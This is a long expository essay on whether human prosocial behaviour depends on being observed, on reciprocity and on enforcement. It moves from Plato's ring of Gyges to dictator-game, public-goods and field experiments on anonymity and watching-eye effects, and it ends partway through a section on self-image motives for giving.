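# Whether human prosocial behaviour depends on reputation, reciprocity and enforcement

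## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits other people, or follows a rule that benefits them, at some sacrifice to the person who acts. Examples include returning a lost wallet and waiting one's turn in a queue. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much of this behaviour depends on the fact that other people are usually watching and able to return a kindness or punish a wrong. In recent decades, economists, psychologists and biologists have tested this with experiments.

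The classic statement of the problem is the story of Gyges, which Glaucon tells in Plato's *The Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning its setting inwards makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court, where he seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that the two would behave alike. He thinks nobody has "such an iron nature that he would stand fast in justice" if he could safely take whatever he liked from the market.

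The prediction rests on a theory of where justice comes from. According to this theory, the best thing is to do wrong and go unpunished, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot secure the best and fear the worst, so they agree on laws that rule out both. A man with the ring can do wrong unpunished, so he no longer needs the agreement. Glaucon attributes this theory to common opinion and wants Socrates to answer it.

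Glaucon also proposes a test that resembles an experiment. The just man would be thought a villain, and the villain thought just, all their lives. Glaucon argues that as long as people honour the just man, nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or about the honours. The test takes the honours away to see whether he still behaves justly.

The ring of Gyges is a rather crude test because it removes the neighbours' opinion, victims' retaliation and legal penalties all at once, and also gives its wearer a power that nobody else has. The story therefore gives no way to tell which of these changes led Gyges to do wrong. The modern question is how much prosocial behaviour remains under each of three conditions, taken separately: when nobody is watching, when no return is possible and when there is no threat of a penalty.

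### The basic notions

The definition of prosocial behaviour given above deliberately leaves out motive, because motive is what is in dispute. Not every researcher would accept this definition, and many offer none. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022) reviewed 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals and found a relevant definition in only 70. Some definitions depend on what the actor intends, some on what the action achieves and some on what society approves of. Praying in private for a friend's health, for example, is prosocial if judged by intention but probably not if judged by results.

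Altruism is a narrower idea. In the psychological sense, it means wanting another person's good for its own sake. Pfattheicher and colleagues give the example of an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment may well make the superior feel good, and the employee wants it to, but only as a means to promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the distinction using the notion of an ultimate desire. A person who wants an espresso, and believes the best one is on Main Street, comes to want to go there. That desire is instrumental because it serves the desire for coffee. Such a chain must end somewhere, in a desire that serves no other, and this is an ultimate desire. Egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while defenders of altruism hold that some aim at the well-being of other people.

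People's motives may be neither egoistic nor altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may have an ultimate desire to do her duty or to obey God, and neither is a desire for her own advantage or anyone else's welfare. Someone who wore the ring and left the market stalls alone purely out of duty would refute Glaucon without being an altruist. So what people do when unobserved and whether they are altruists are separate questions.

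Reputation is what others believe about a person's past conduct, so far as it affects how they will treat that person. It requires some observability, meaning that others can learn what the person did. Direct reciprocity is helping someone who may later return the help. In indirect reciprocity, third parties help a person because they know that he has helped others. Enforcement covers the penalties that an authority or a group imposes for breaking a rule, given some chance of detection.

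An internalised norm, by contrast, is a rule that a person follows because breaking it feels wrong, even if no one would find out. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, say that people value such a norm as an end in itself and feel guilt or shame when they violate it. They exclude behaviour motivated mainly by rewards, punishment or concern for reputation, and they treat internalisation as a matter of degree. When they asked 535 online participants about their reasons for following various rules, rules about harm were the most internalised and conventions the least. These are reports of what people think they would do, and they may be insincere. Glaucon argued that people would praise a man who never misused the ring to one another's faces, but privately think him an idiot.

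### Four meanings of "depends"

Asking whether good conduct depends on rewards and penalties can mean asking any of four questions: whether the disposition to behave well evolved because of them, whether they motivate a person now, whether they are needed to maintain the habit, and whether a group needs them to remain stable. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other three.

First, natural selection may have favoured a disposition because, over many generations, those who had it did better. Parental care is the clearest case. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants, so the care depends historically on a reward. Yet a mother who sits up with a sick child may want only the child's recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who use it to separate psychological altruism from biological altruism.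 In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness (roughly, the number of descendants) and raises that of others. The mother's care typically does not meet this definition, but she may still be a perfect psychological altruist.

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which explain why selection favoured a trait, from proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism at work in the individual. (This sense of "ultimate" is unrelated to ultimate desires.) Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, examines a dispute about strong reciprocity, the disposition to reward cooperators and punish defectors at a cost, even when no gain can follow. Critics accused its advocates of presenting a proximate mechanism as an ultimate explanation of human cooperation. Vromen thinks this criticism is mistaken, because the advocates regard strong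 reciprocity as a motive that itself needs an evolutionary explanation, and have built models to provide one.

Some philosophers classify a desire partly by how the person acquired it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz call a desire for another's good only "non-classically" altruistic if the person acquired it by being rewarded for it. They still call it altruistic, so the disagreement is more about a label than about what the person wants.

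Most people who ask the question are asking about present motive, meaning whether a person is currently trying to earn a reward or avoid a penalty. An employee who flatters to win a promotion is doing this, and may well stop once he is promoted. Very little else follows from his motive. He may be kind at home, where kindness can't earn him a promotion. His flattery is not evidence about how kindness evolved, and his office may run perfectly well on the goodwill of colleagues who aren't seeking a reward.

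Upkeep is harder to see. Suppose a shopkeeper grew up in a town where inspectors checked the scales, and has given honest weight ever since. He can truthfully say that he never thinks about penalties. Would he still give honest weight after twenty years in a town without inspectors, and would his children? Perhaps the habit lasts only if someone in the neighbourhood is occasionally punished. In that case his honesty depends on enforcement, even though fear plays no part in any single sale.

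Lastly, a group's cooperation can collapse even when most of its members are willing to cooperate. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, recall the queues at American petrol stations during the 1979 oil crisis, where drivers who cut in set off fistfights and, in one case, a fatal shooting. An orderly queue benefits everybody in it, but once it dissolves each driver does best to push in too. In a queue of ten drivers, one might push in whatever the others do, another after seeing one person do it, another after seeing two, and so on up to the last. All ten end up pushing in, although nine would have waited in an orderly queue. An attendant who stops the first driver keeps the whole queue orderly, even though none of the other nine was waiting out of fear of the attendant. The nine are conditional cooperators: they contribute more when others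 contribute, or when they expect others to. Order in such a group may therefore depend heavily on enforcement, even though enforcement motivates almost none of its members.

### The games

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from four games, which participants play for real money. The games' rules reduce a social situation to who can gain what, and at whose expense.

*Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) describes the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and may give none, some or all of it to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the second player (the responder) may refuse the first player's offer, and then neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who counted on this would offer the least possible. But a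 proposer who suspects that responders will refuse a small offer out of resentment has a selfish reason to offer more. The dictator game removes that reason, so the difference between offers in the two games roughly measures how much of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game was fear of refusal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player receives T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) when both cooperate, P (the punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

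The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter used, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common project and how many to keep. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, whoever contributed. Each token in the project therefore pays every member 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 tokens. This figure is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. A player's earnings are

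20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6, while the group of four gets back 1.6 in total, a net gain of 0.6. Contributing nothing is best for a selfish player whenever the MPCR is below 1, and full contribution by everyone is best for the group whenever the MPCR is above one divided by the number of players (here 0.25). The game is a dilemma when the MPCR is between these two limits.

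| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

The lone free rider keeps his 20 tokens, collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the others' contributions, and ends up with 44. Each of the three contributors ends up with only 24. If he had contributed too, all four would have had 32, so he gains 12 tokens by free riding and each of the others loses 8. The sums of money are often small. The experiment in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, with 182 male volunteers from a German university, used the same numbers with each unit worth five euro cents, so a lone free rider gained an extra 60 cents a round.

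The public goods game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when there are two players and each must contribute all or nothing. With the same 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6, two contributors earn 32 each and two defectors earn 20 each, while a defector paired with a contributor earns 36 and the contributor earns 16. These payoffs satisfy the required ordering T > R > P > S (36 > 32 > 20 > 16).

People also help in situations with a different structure. Raihani and Bshary describe two drivers who meet at a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Here the sucker's payoff is better than mutual defection (T > R > S > P), so a selfish driver who expects no help will shovel. Everyday help may sometimes be of this kind and so need no unselfish motive. The prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game have the advantage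 that helping always costs the helper money.

### Taking the supports away one at a time

Real dealings mix reputation, reciprocity and enforcement, but an experimenter can vary them separately, most commonly by controlling who meets whom.

Under partner matching the same people play together every round, so a player can hope that generosity now will bring generosity later. Under stranger matching the computer draws new groups each round. Fehr and Gächter ran both for ten rounds. Their stranger condition had 24 people in the room, and the chance of landing with the same three partners in the next round was about 1 in 1,800. The chance of meeting at least one of them again was better than one in three, but the players were anonymous, so nobody could have known when this happened. Strictly, a one-shot game is played once, with a partner the player will not meet again. Repeated play among strangers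 comes close to this and gives people time to learn the rules. To meet the objection that it is still not quite one-shot, Fehr and Gächter added a "perfect stranger" condition in which no two people met twice.

Partner matching alone does not separate the effect of a group's shared future from the effect of each member's track record. Fehr and Gächter separated them by keeping partner groups together while preventing players from following one person's conduct over time. Players saw either only the group's total or individual contributions in an order that the computer shuffled every round. Fehr and Gächter also announced that there would be exactly ten rounds. A selfish player gives nothing in the tenth because there are no later rounds to affect. If all players are selfish and know that the others are, nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, so they give nothing in the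 ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under standard economic assumptions, contributions should therefore be zero from the first round in every condition, and any contribution needs another explanation.

Even when players are anonymous to one another, the experimenter usually knows who gave what, if only in order to pay them. In a double-blind design, neither the other participants nor the experimenter can link a decision to a person, for instance because participants handle unmarked envelopes out of sight. Enforcement is easier to vary, because the experimenter can run the same game with and without a stage in which players can fine one another.

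Even with these precautions, experiments do not quite reproduce the ring of Gyges, because participants know they are in a study. Someone who is given money and invited to pass some on may guess that the study is about generosity and give more because of it. Double-blind procedures hide who gave, but they do not prevent that guess.

Participants may also doubt that they are unobserved, or behave as if they doubted it. *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* tested the effect of feeling watched by comparing public goods contributions with and without equipment recording the players' gaze, and found no difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of the laboratory itself, because the players without the equipment were also in one and may already have felt just as observed. *Super-additive cooperation* sets out the hypothesis that human psychology treats any first meeting as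 the possible start of a long relationship, because needless courtesy does less harm than a ruined reputation. If so, telling people that a game is one-shot may change what they believe without changing how they react.

Evidence collected by Raihani and Bshary makes this worry less serious. People cooperate more when their contributions are public and less when a relationship is about to end, so they do notice the conditions they are in. A difference in giving between two conditions is therefore usually better evidence than the level of giving in either. If giving falls when the experimenter removes observers, then observers mattered. Any giving that remains might come from concern for others, an internalised norm, or a lingering suspicion that somebody will find out, and we cannot tell from the game alone how much each contributes.

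Raihani and Bshary add that laboratory games poorly represent dealings between strangers in other ways. Players usually cannot choose their partners or leave a bad one. They often make a single irrevocable choice, whereas two traders who meet on a road can exchange goods a little at a time and stop at the first sign of cheating. Removing these safeguards makes the test of unrewarded cooperation more severe, but it also makes the setting less familiar, and people in an unfamiliar setting may act as they do elsewhere.

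Laboratory experiments cannot remove the habits that people bring with them. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* contrasts the idea of strong reciprocity with the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that self-interested people who profit from cooperating in repeated dealings develop cooperative intuitions, then apply them in one-shot games where cooperating does not benefit them. *From good institutions to good norms* offers some support for the general idea, because the quality of the institutions that people experienced in the experiment carried over into how prosocially they behaved afterwards. A generous choice in an anonymous one-shot game is therefore fair evidence that the player is not calculating a return at that moment, but it is hardly evidence that the generosity would last without outside support. A laboratory session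 lasts an afternoon, whereas Glaucon wanted his just man to live without honour until his death. Researchers can learn whether honesty wears away over years without sanctions only from places where sanctions lapsed or were never strong.

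## Reputation: giving when others cannot know

An act can affect a person's reputation only if other people learn both what happened and who did it. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, treat these as the two components of observability, and an experimenter can reveal one without the other. Players in a public goods game may see each contribution next to a number, so that they can follow player 7 from round to round without knowing who that is. Alternatively, they may see one another's faces but not the contributions. Even full observability does not guarantee a reputation. A pedestrian in a foreign city sees the motorist who stops for him, but will never have a chance to treat the motorist better or worse for it.

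In the usual dictator game, the recipient does not know who the dictator is, but does know that somebody had money to divide and how much of it he passed on. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that such situations are very rare outside the laboratory. A man with food to spare can share it openly or hoard it in secret, and if he hoards it, his neighbour never learns that there was anything to share. When an anonymous dictator keeps everything, however, the recipient knows that someone turned him down. Some dictators may give to avoid that, and their gifts are then poor evidence of what they would do in real privacy.

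### Giving in the dictator game

Dictators give away about 28 per cent of their money on average, according to Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of published experiments, as cited in Raihani and Bshary's *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* (2012). Zhang and Ortmann later reanalysed Engel's data and found his results robust, except for his treatment of games in which the dictator may also take money from the recipient (FORRT, *Dictator games*).

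Few dictators give anything close to the average. Typically about a third give nothing and about a fifth give exactly half. In Raihani and Bshary's own experiment, with 388 dictators recruited online, half was the most common gift. In the ordinary version of Winking's game, 49 per cent gave nothing, and the median gift among those who gave was half. The average can therefore move a good deal when only a few people change what they give. If ten dictators in a hundred switch from giving half to giving nothing, the average gift falls by five percentage points.

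Hoffman and colleagues ran the best-known double-blind version in 1994. Only 36 per cent of their dictators gave anything, and the average gift was 9.2 per cent of the money, less than half of what dictators had given in a comparable experiment that was not double-blind. Winking and Mizer later used a very similar procedure in Las Vegas, with casino chips instead of cash. Each person received an envelope marked "KEEP", another marked "GIVE", $20 in real chips and six fakes, according to a passage from their paper quoted in a LessWrong post, *Are all dictator game results artifacts*. The fakes presumably let someone who gave nothing hand over an envelope that was not empty.

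Some later double-blind experiments have produced larger gifts. Raihani and Bshary's dictators gave away 34 per cent on average, though they had only 50 cents to divide. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) found that about 54 per cent of Canadian students gave half of their $10 when anonymous. These experiments differed from Hoffman's in their participants, stakes and instructions, so the gap between 9 and 34 per cent can't be attributed to secrecy. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable.

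Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, suspected that dictators give in order to look fair to the recipient and the experimenter. In two experiments with 290 participants, they increased anonymity with the randomised response technique, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. A private chance event determines some people's answers, so no single answer reveals the truth about the person who gave it. Suppose each dictator secretly tosses a coin, gives nothing if it lands heads, and chooses freely if it lands tails. Neither the recipient nor the experimenter can then tell whether an empty envelope was due to the coin or to the dictator's choice. The experimenter can still estimate how many of the free choosers gave. If 15 of 100 envelopes contain money, 15 of the roughly 50 free choosers gave something, or about 30 per cent. They found that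 the technique reduced giving to negligible amounts compared with the standard double-blind game.

This is the best laboratory evidence in Glaucon's favour. But a procedure designed to excuse empty envelopes may also suggest to participants that the experimenter expects them. Winking raises the same worry about his own experiment, which used a simpler method to keep the game secret from the recipient. He gave each of 383 online participants a dollar to divide in steps of five cents. In the ordinary condition, the recipient learned about the game and the gift. In the private condition, the recipient never heard of the game and got any gift as an unexplained bonus for filling in a survey.

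Privacy lowered the average gift by almost a third, from 19.3 to 13.5 cents, though chance could account for the fall (p = 0.07 on one test and 0.14 on another). It also raised the share who gave nothing from 49 to 57 per cent. In a further condition, the recipient learned of the game only if the dictator gave nothing. The share giving nothing dropped to 34 per cent, while the share giving the minimum of five cents rose from 5 to 16 per cent. So some dictators would pay a little to prevent a stranger from learning that they had refused him. But when Winking hid the game only from recipients who got nothing, the average gift was 18.3 cents, hardly below that in the ordinary condition. Most people who give half evidently don't do so just to avoid the recipient's disappointment.

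Secrecy could reduce giving by changing what people think they ought to do, or by making them less willing to pay to do it. *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave* (2020) tries to separate the two, and reports a case in which both the norm and the willingness to pay for following it changed, so behaviour did not simply track the norm. A dictator who keeps the money in private may therefore still believe he ought to share it.

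### Giving outside the laboratory

In their best-known experiment, published in 2013, Winking and Mizer observed people who did not know they were in a study. According to *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, an actor approached people waiting alone at a Las Vegas bus stop, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them the $20 in casino chips he still had. A second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone. The people waiting could keep all the chips or share them with this stranger, and almost none of them shared.

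Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, got a very different result in the Dutch city of Tilburg. He put transparent envelopes into 40 randomly chosen letterboxes, as if they had been misdelivered. Each was addressed to a university volunteer and held two five-euro notes and a card thanking him. The volunteer lived at number 27 on his street, so Stoop chose only other houses numbered 27 to make the mistake believable. To get a genuine postmark, he first posted each envelope to the volunteer and collected it again the same day. Twenty of the 40 households returned the envelope with money in it.

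He then compared this with three versions in which people knew they were in a study. Participants took an envelope from a pile, learned that nobody could trace it to them, and decided in private whether to send it on. Again, 40 people took part in each version.

| Who received the envelope | Aware of the study? | Returned with money, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | Yes | 23 |
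| Citizens in a laboratory | Yes | 17 |
| Citizens who read the instructions at home | Yes | 16 |
| Citizens who found it in their letterbox | No | 20 |

Knowing about the study made no detectable difference. But the samples were small. Stoop calculated that he would have needed 1,296 people in each version to establish a difference of about five per cent. Postal losses were not a serious problem, since 146 of 148 test envelopes arrived.

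Half the households in Tilburg returned the money, while almost nobody at the bus stop shared, and the most important difference is who owned it. People at the bus stop were given the chips and had every right to keep them, but the notes in the envelope belonged to a named volunteer, so keeping them was close to theft. Stoop built the volunteer's ownership into his laboratory versions too, and suggests that it may have mattered more than whether anyone was watching. His envelopes also let people see exactly what the volunteer would lose, which makes them more like a lost wallet than a dictator game, and returning them showed honesty more clearly than generosity.

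In a comment at Decision Science News, Guido Biele pointed out that the usual laboratory instructions introduce the recipient as someone with whom the dictator could share. At the bus stop, the stranger either got no such introduction or was simply a passer-by who had not turned up for an experiment. People who pocketed the chips may never have thought of dividing them. This only partly defends the laboratory results, because few windfalls in ordinary life come with a suggestion to share them. But the experiment did change two things at once, since people did not know they were in a study and had much less reason to think that sharing was an option.

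The letterbox study did not fully rule out reputation as a motive either. Eleven of the 20 returned envelopes in Tilburg came back by hand, most often from people who lived near the volunteer. Some of them may have hoped to meet him.

*The external validity of giving in the dictator game* (Franzen and Pointner, 2013) connects the two kinds of evidence by following the same people. Franzen and Pointner ran double-blind dictator games and later sent the participants apparently misdirected letters containing money. One group received 10 euros four to five weeks after the game, and another received 20 Swiss francs two years after it. In both groups, people who had given something in the laboratory returned the letter more often than people who had given nothing. Laboratory giving therefore at least partly reflects a lasting difference between people. An artificial setting may inflate the amounts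 people give without creating that difference.

### What being observed adds

Bradley and colleagues pooled 134 studies from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants in all, that compared observed with unobserved behaviour. The studies covered blood donation, volunteering and voting as well as games. The average correlation between observability and prosocial behaviour was r = 0.141 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175), and they saw no sign of publication bias.

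A correlation of this size is easier to grasp as a difference between two groups. For groups of equal size, the difference in standard deviations is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which gives 0.28 here. For bargaining games, the category that includes the dictator game, r was 0.119 and so d is 0.24. In Winking's ordinary condition the standard deviation of gifts was 24.9 cents in the dollar. Observation would therefore raise a typical gift by about 0.24 × 24.9 = 6 cents in the dollar.

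The effect varied enormously between studies. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.179, which is larger than their average. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of them lie between −0.2 and +0.46, and in roughly one setting out of five observation makes people less prosocial. Several features of the studies help to explain the differences:

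| Feature of the study | Average r | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Onlookers who take no other part | 0.352 | 12 |
| Only the experimenter watches | 0.200 | 12 |
| Other participants watch | 0.154 | 45 |
| Nobody watches, but something suggests it | 0.100 | 49 |
| Observers can later respond to the decision | 0.248 | 24 |
| Observers cannot respond | 0.119 | 110 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | 25 |
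| A single decision | 0.106 | 94 |
| Social dilemmas, such as public goods games | 0.251 | 26 |
| Bargaining games | 0.119 | 74 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | 99 |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.077 | 35 |

Much of this fits the idea that people behave prosocially to build a reputation. Being observed has about twice as much effect when somebody can later reward or punish the decision, and more than twice as much when people decide repeatedly. But these features often occur together, and when Bradley and colleagues analysed them together, only repetition made a significant difference.

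Future benefits explain the result for onlookers less well. Onlookers had the largest effect, even though they took no part in the game and so could not repay anyone. In one of these experiments they stood directly behind the players. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such close scrutiny matters in itself, or that players wondered what would happen if they met the onlooker afterwards. Twelve studies are too few to settle the question, but embarrassment would explain the result at least as well as any calculation of future benefits.

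Raihani and Bshary describe a field experiment by Soetevent in which churches collected money in either closed bags or open baskets. The same people were asked to give in both cases, and only the visibility of their donations changed. They gave less when the bags hid their donations. Bradley and colleagues cite two field experiments by Lambarraa and Riener on charitable giving in Morocco as evidence that observability can also reduce giving, perhaps because Islamic teaching commends private charity, and a conspicuous gift may damage the giver's reputation where people admire discretion.

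### The watching eyes

In 2005 Haley and Fessler reported that people in a dictator game gave more when their computer displayed a pair of stylised eyes. Others found similar effects outside the laboratory, including on donations in a supermarket. The claim mattered because it supported the suspicion that people keep protecting their reputations even when told that nobody is watching.

The effect looked smaller as researchers studied it more closely. Nettle and colleagues concluded in 2013 that images of eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the amount. Sparks and Barclay found in the same year that the images worked only if participants saw them briefly. Two later meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues found no overall effect on generosity. Bradley and colleagues found a small positive effect in settings where nobody is really watching, but their figure also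 covers other cues, such as sentence puzzles that remind people of being in public. In Raihani and Bshary's online experiment, dictators who saw eyes gave 15 cents out of 50, those who saw a black square 16, those who saw no picture 17 and those who saw flowers 19. The eyes had no significant effect, but the flowers, included only for comparison, increased giving.

Rotella and colleagues tried more directly to reproduce the original finding, with 355 students who each had $10 to divide. Some saw eyes on the screen just before deciding, some saw a blank screen, and some wore a numbered badge and knew that a board would display everyone's number and decision at the end. The sample gave a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Sparks and Barclay had reported. Gifts did not differ between the three conditions, and averaged $4.06 overall. Students who had seen the eyes did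 not report feeling more watched than those who hadn't.

It is more surprising that real publicity made no difference, since the students with badges did feel more observed. One possible reason is that most of these students gave exactly half, about the most that dictators usually give, which left little room for an increase. Another is that the observers had no later chance to respond to a mean or generous decision, a condition in which Bradley and colleagues found smaller effects.

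Pictures of watching eyes do not reliably increase giving, which strengthens the case that people give for reasons other than reputation. If they did, a sceptic could attribute any anonymous gift to a sense of being watched. The sceptic can still point out that students in Rotella and colleagues' anonymous condition felt somewhat observed, probably because they were in a laboratory with other people.

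### Bots, names and scores

If reputation works by attracting help from third parties, it should matter most when a third party is ready to help. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested this with 1,985 American participants. Each had a token that would double in value if given away. In some decisions, nobody would find out what the participant did. In others, a third player would find out and could then choose whether to give the participant a token.

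The odds of giving were about four times as high when the third player could see and respond, though the probability of giving rose by a smaller factor. When all the players were human, Harrell and Traeger's estimates imply that a typical participant would give about 59 per cent of the time in private and 83 per cent when a reward was possible.

Some of the other players were bots, which participants knew to be simple computer programs. People were much less willing to give to a bot, even when a human observer could reward them for it. They also rewarded help given to bots less often, with 68 per cent giving to a person who had helped another person and 63 per cent to a person who had helped a bot. In a separate experiment, 2,192 people passed tokens around networks of four. Those who knew that two of the other members were bots cared about their reputations just as much but gave less, because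 they thought a bot deserved help less. A wish for a good reputation makes people help only those whom their observers think worth helping.

Hoenow (2025), in *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, studied what happens when people learn who their partners are but not what they do, the opposite of Winking's ordinary dictator game. In the study, 144 people from ten Namibian villages played a public goods game in groups of four. Players who knew only that their partners were among the 11 other people in their part of the workshop contributed 4.44 coins out of 10 on average, while players who sat with their partners contributed 3.31. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065), but it was larger and clearly significant among the 114 players who had answered both questions about the rules correctly.

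Individual contributions stayed secret in both conditions, so they could not affect anyone's reputation. The conditions differed in whether players could see who their partners were. Those who could see their partners contributed more when they were sitting with friends or relatives, and groups made up entirely of friends and relatives contributed about as much as groups whose members did not know who their partners were. Hoenow suggests that players with unknown partners may have pictured a typical fellow villager or hoped that their relatives were in the group, while those who saw their partners may have been reminded of local rivalries. Whatever the reason, letting people see who is in their group is not a substitute for letting them see what each member contributes.

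Reputational information can also reduce cooperation when it has little to do with conduct. Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, asked participants about their finances, social status and moral behaviour, then gave them a grade of A, B or C that supposedly reflected their answers but was in fact random. In a public goods game with 1,116 online participants, people contributed less when they could see the grades. The drop was significant among those with an A or a B, and people with high grades were especially reluctant to contribute when their partners had low ones.

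A second experiment used a trust game, in which a sender passes credits to a receiver, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to return. Senders passed on slightly less when they saw grades, but this is weak evidence because everyone played the round without grades first and may have become more cautious with practice. The stronger evidence is that receivers returned less to senders with low grades for the same transfer. A person with a C therefore earned less by trusting others than a person with an A, even though the grades were meaningless. A reputation encourages good conduct only if it depends on conduct, and nothing players did in the game could change their grades. The grades therefore gave them no reason to behave well and only affected how others treated them.

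### How much giving depends on observation

Several of these results suggest that observation accounts for roughly a fifth to a half of what dictators give, which would leave an average gift of about 14 to 22 per cent of the money in private. The meta-analysis implies that privacy lowers the average gift by about 6 percentage points, a fifth of the usual 28 per cent. Winking's private condition lowered gifts by 30 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind procedure cut them by half or slightly more. In Harrell and Traeger's study, which used a different game, the typical participant would give 29 per cent less often with no prospect of reward.

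Some experiments fall well outside this range. Giving almost vanished under the randomised response technique and at the Las Vegas bus stop, whereas Raihani and Bshary's anonymous online dictators gave more than the usual average. People may give close to nothing from a windfall when nobody suggests sharing it. When the money plainly belonged to someone else, Stoop found that about half of the people he tested returned it, with no detectable difference between those who knew about the study and those who did not.

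Private giving is also more uneven than the average suggests. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, 64 per cent of dictators gave nothing. The average gift was 9.2 per cent of the money, so the other 36 per cent must have given about a quarter of theirs on average (9.2 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 26 per cent).

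## Self-image: caring about others or wanting to seem good

The 36 per cent of Hoffman and colleagues' dictators who gave something in secret could not gain a reputation by it, so they must have had another reason. They may have cared about the recipient, wanted to think of themselves as decent people, or disliked the thought of a stranger opening an empty envelope, even though the stranger would never know who had left it empty.

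Concern for the recipient, or psychological altruism, means wanting the other person to have the money. A self-image motive is a desire to think well of oneself, regardless of what others think. Discomfort at disappointing the recipient depends on what the giver believes the recipient is hoping for, so it disappears if the giver believes the recipient is hoping for nothing.

All three motives can produce the same gift, but they lead to different behaviour when the giver can avoid the situation. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, compare this to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. Someone who wants the beggar to have money has no reason to cross. Someone who only hates disappointing him can cross to avoid doing so. Someone who wants to think well of himself may cross if he can tell himself he was going that way anyway, but not if he would notice that he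 was avoiding the beggar.

| Motive for giving | Can pay to keep the recipient from learning of the game | Recipient will never learn of the game | Can avoid learning how the choice affects the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | Stays and gives | Gives | Finds out |
| Discomfort at disappointing an expectation | Leaves | Gives nothing | Gains nothing by avoiding it |
| Wish to think well of oneself | Leaves if leaving does not feel mean | Gives | Avoids it if ignorance is a good enough excuse |

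### Paying to leave

Dana and colleagues asked 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 in whole dollars between themselves and a recipient. After each dictator had decided, but before the recipient had heard anything, the researchers offered the dictator $9 to call the game off. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn about the game. Nobody who cares only about the amounts of money should accept. A selfish dictator would do better to keep all $10, and one who cares about the recipient would do better to keep $9 and give away the other dollar.

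Eleven of the 40 dictators (28 per cent) took the $9, as did 9 of 21 (43 per cent) in a second experiment. Of the 43 dictators in the two experiments who had decided to give something, 17 changed their minds and left the recipient with nothing.

The dictators who left might have done so to escape responsibility, to avoid having to choose, or because the experimenter seemed to be suggesting it. To test this, Dana and colleagues gave 24 other dictators the same offer in a private game like Winking's, which the recipient would never hear about. Only one left. Those explanations apply equally to the private game, so the difference must have come from what the recipient would know. Li and Cox's *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* reports a similar result in a trust game, where more people failed to repay a partner's trust when the partner could not tell.

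Dana and colleagues express the discomfort as a formula. A dictator with X dollars who gives m, and believes that the recipient expects μ, has a utility of

U = X − m − α(μ − m), for gifts up to μ,

where α measures how much the dictator minds falling short. If α is above 1, each dollar of shortfall hurts more than a dollar is worth, so the dictator gives the full μ. If α is below 1, the dictator gives nothing. With $10 to divide and an expected gift of $5, giving nothing is worth 10 − 5α and leaving is worth 9, so even a dictator who keeps everything will pay to leave if α is above 0.2.

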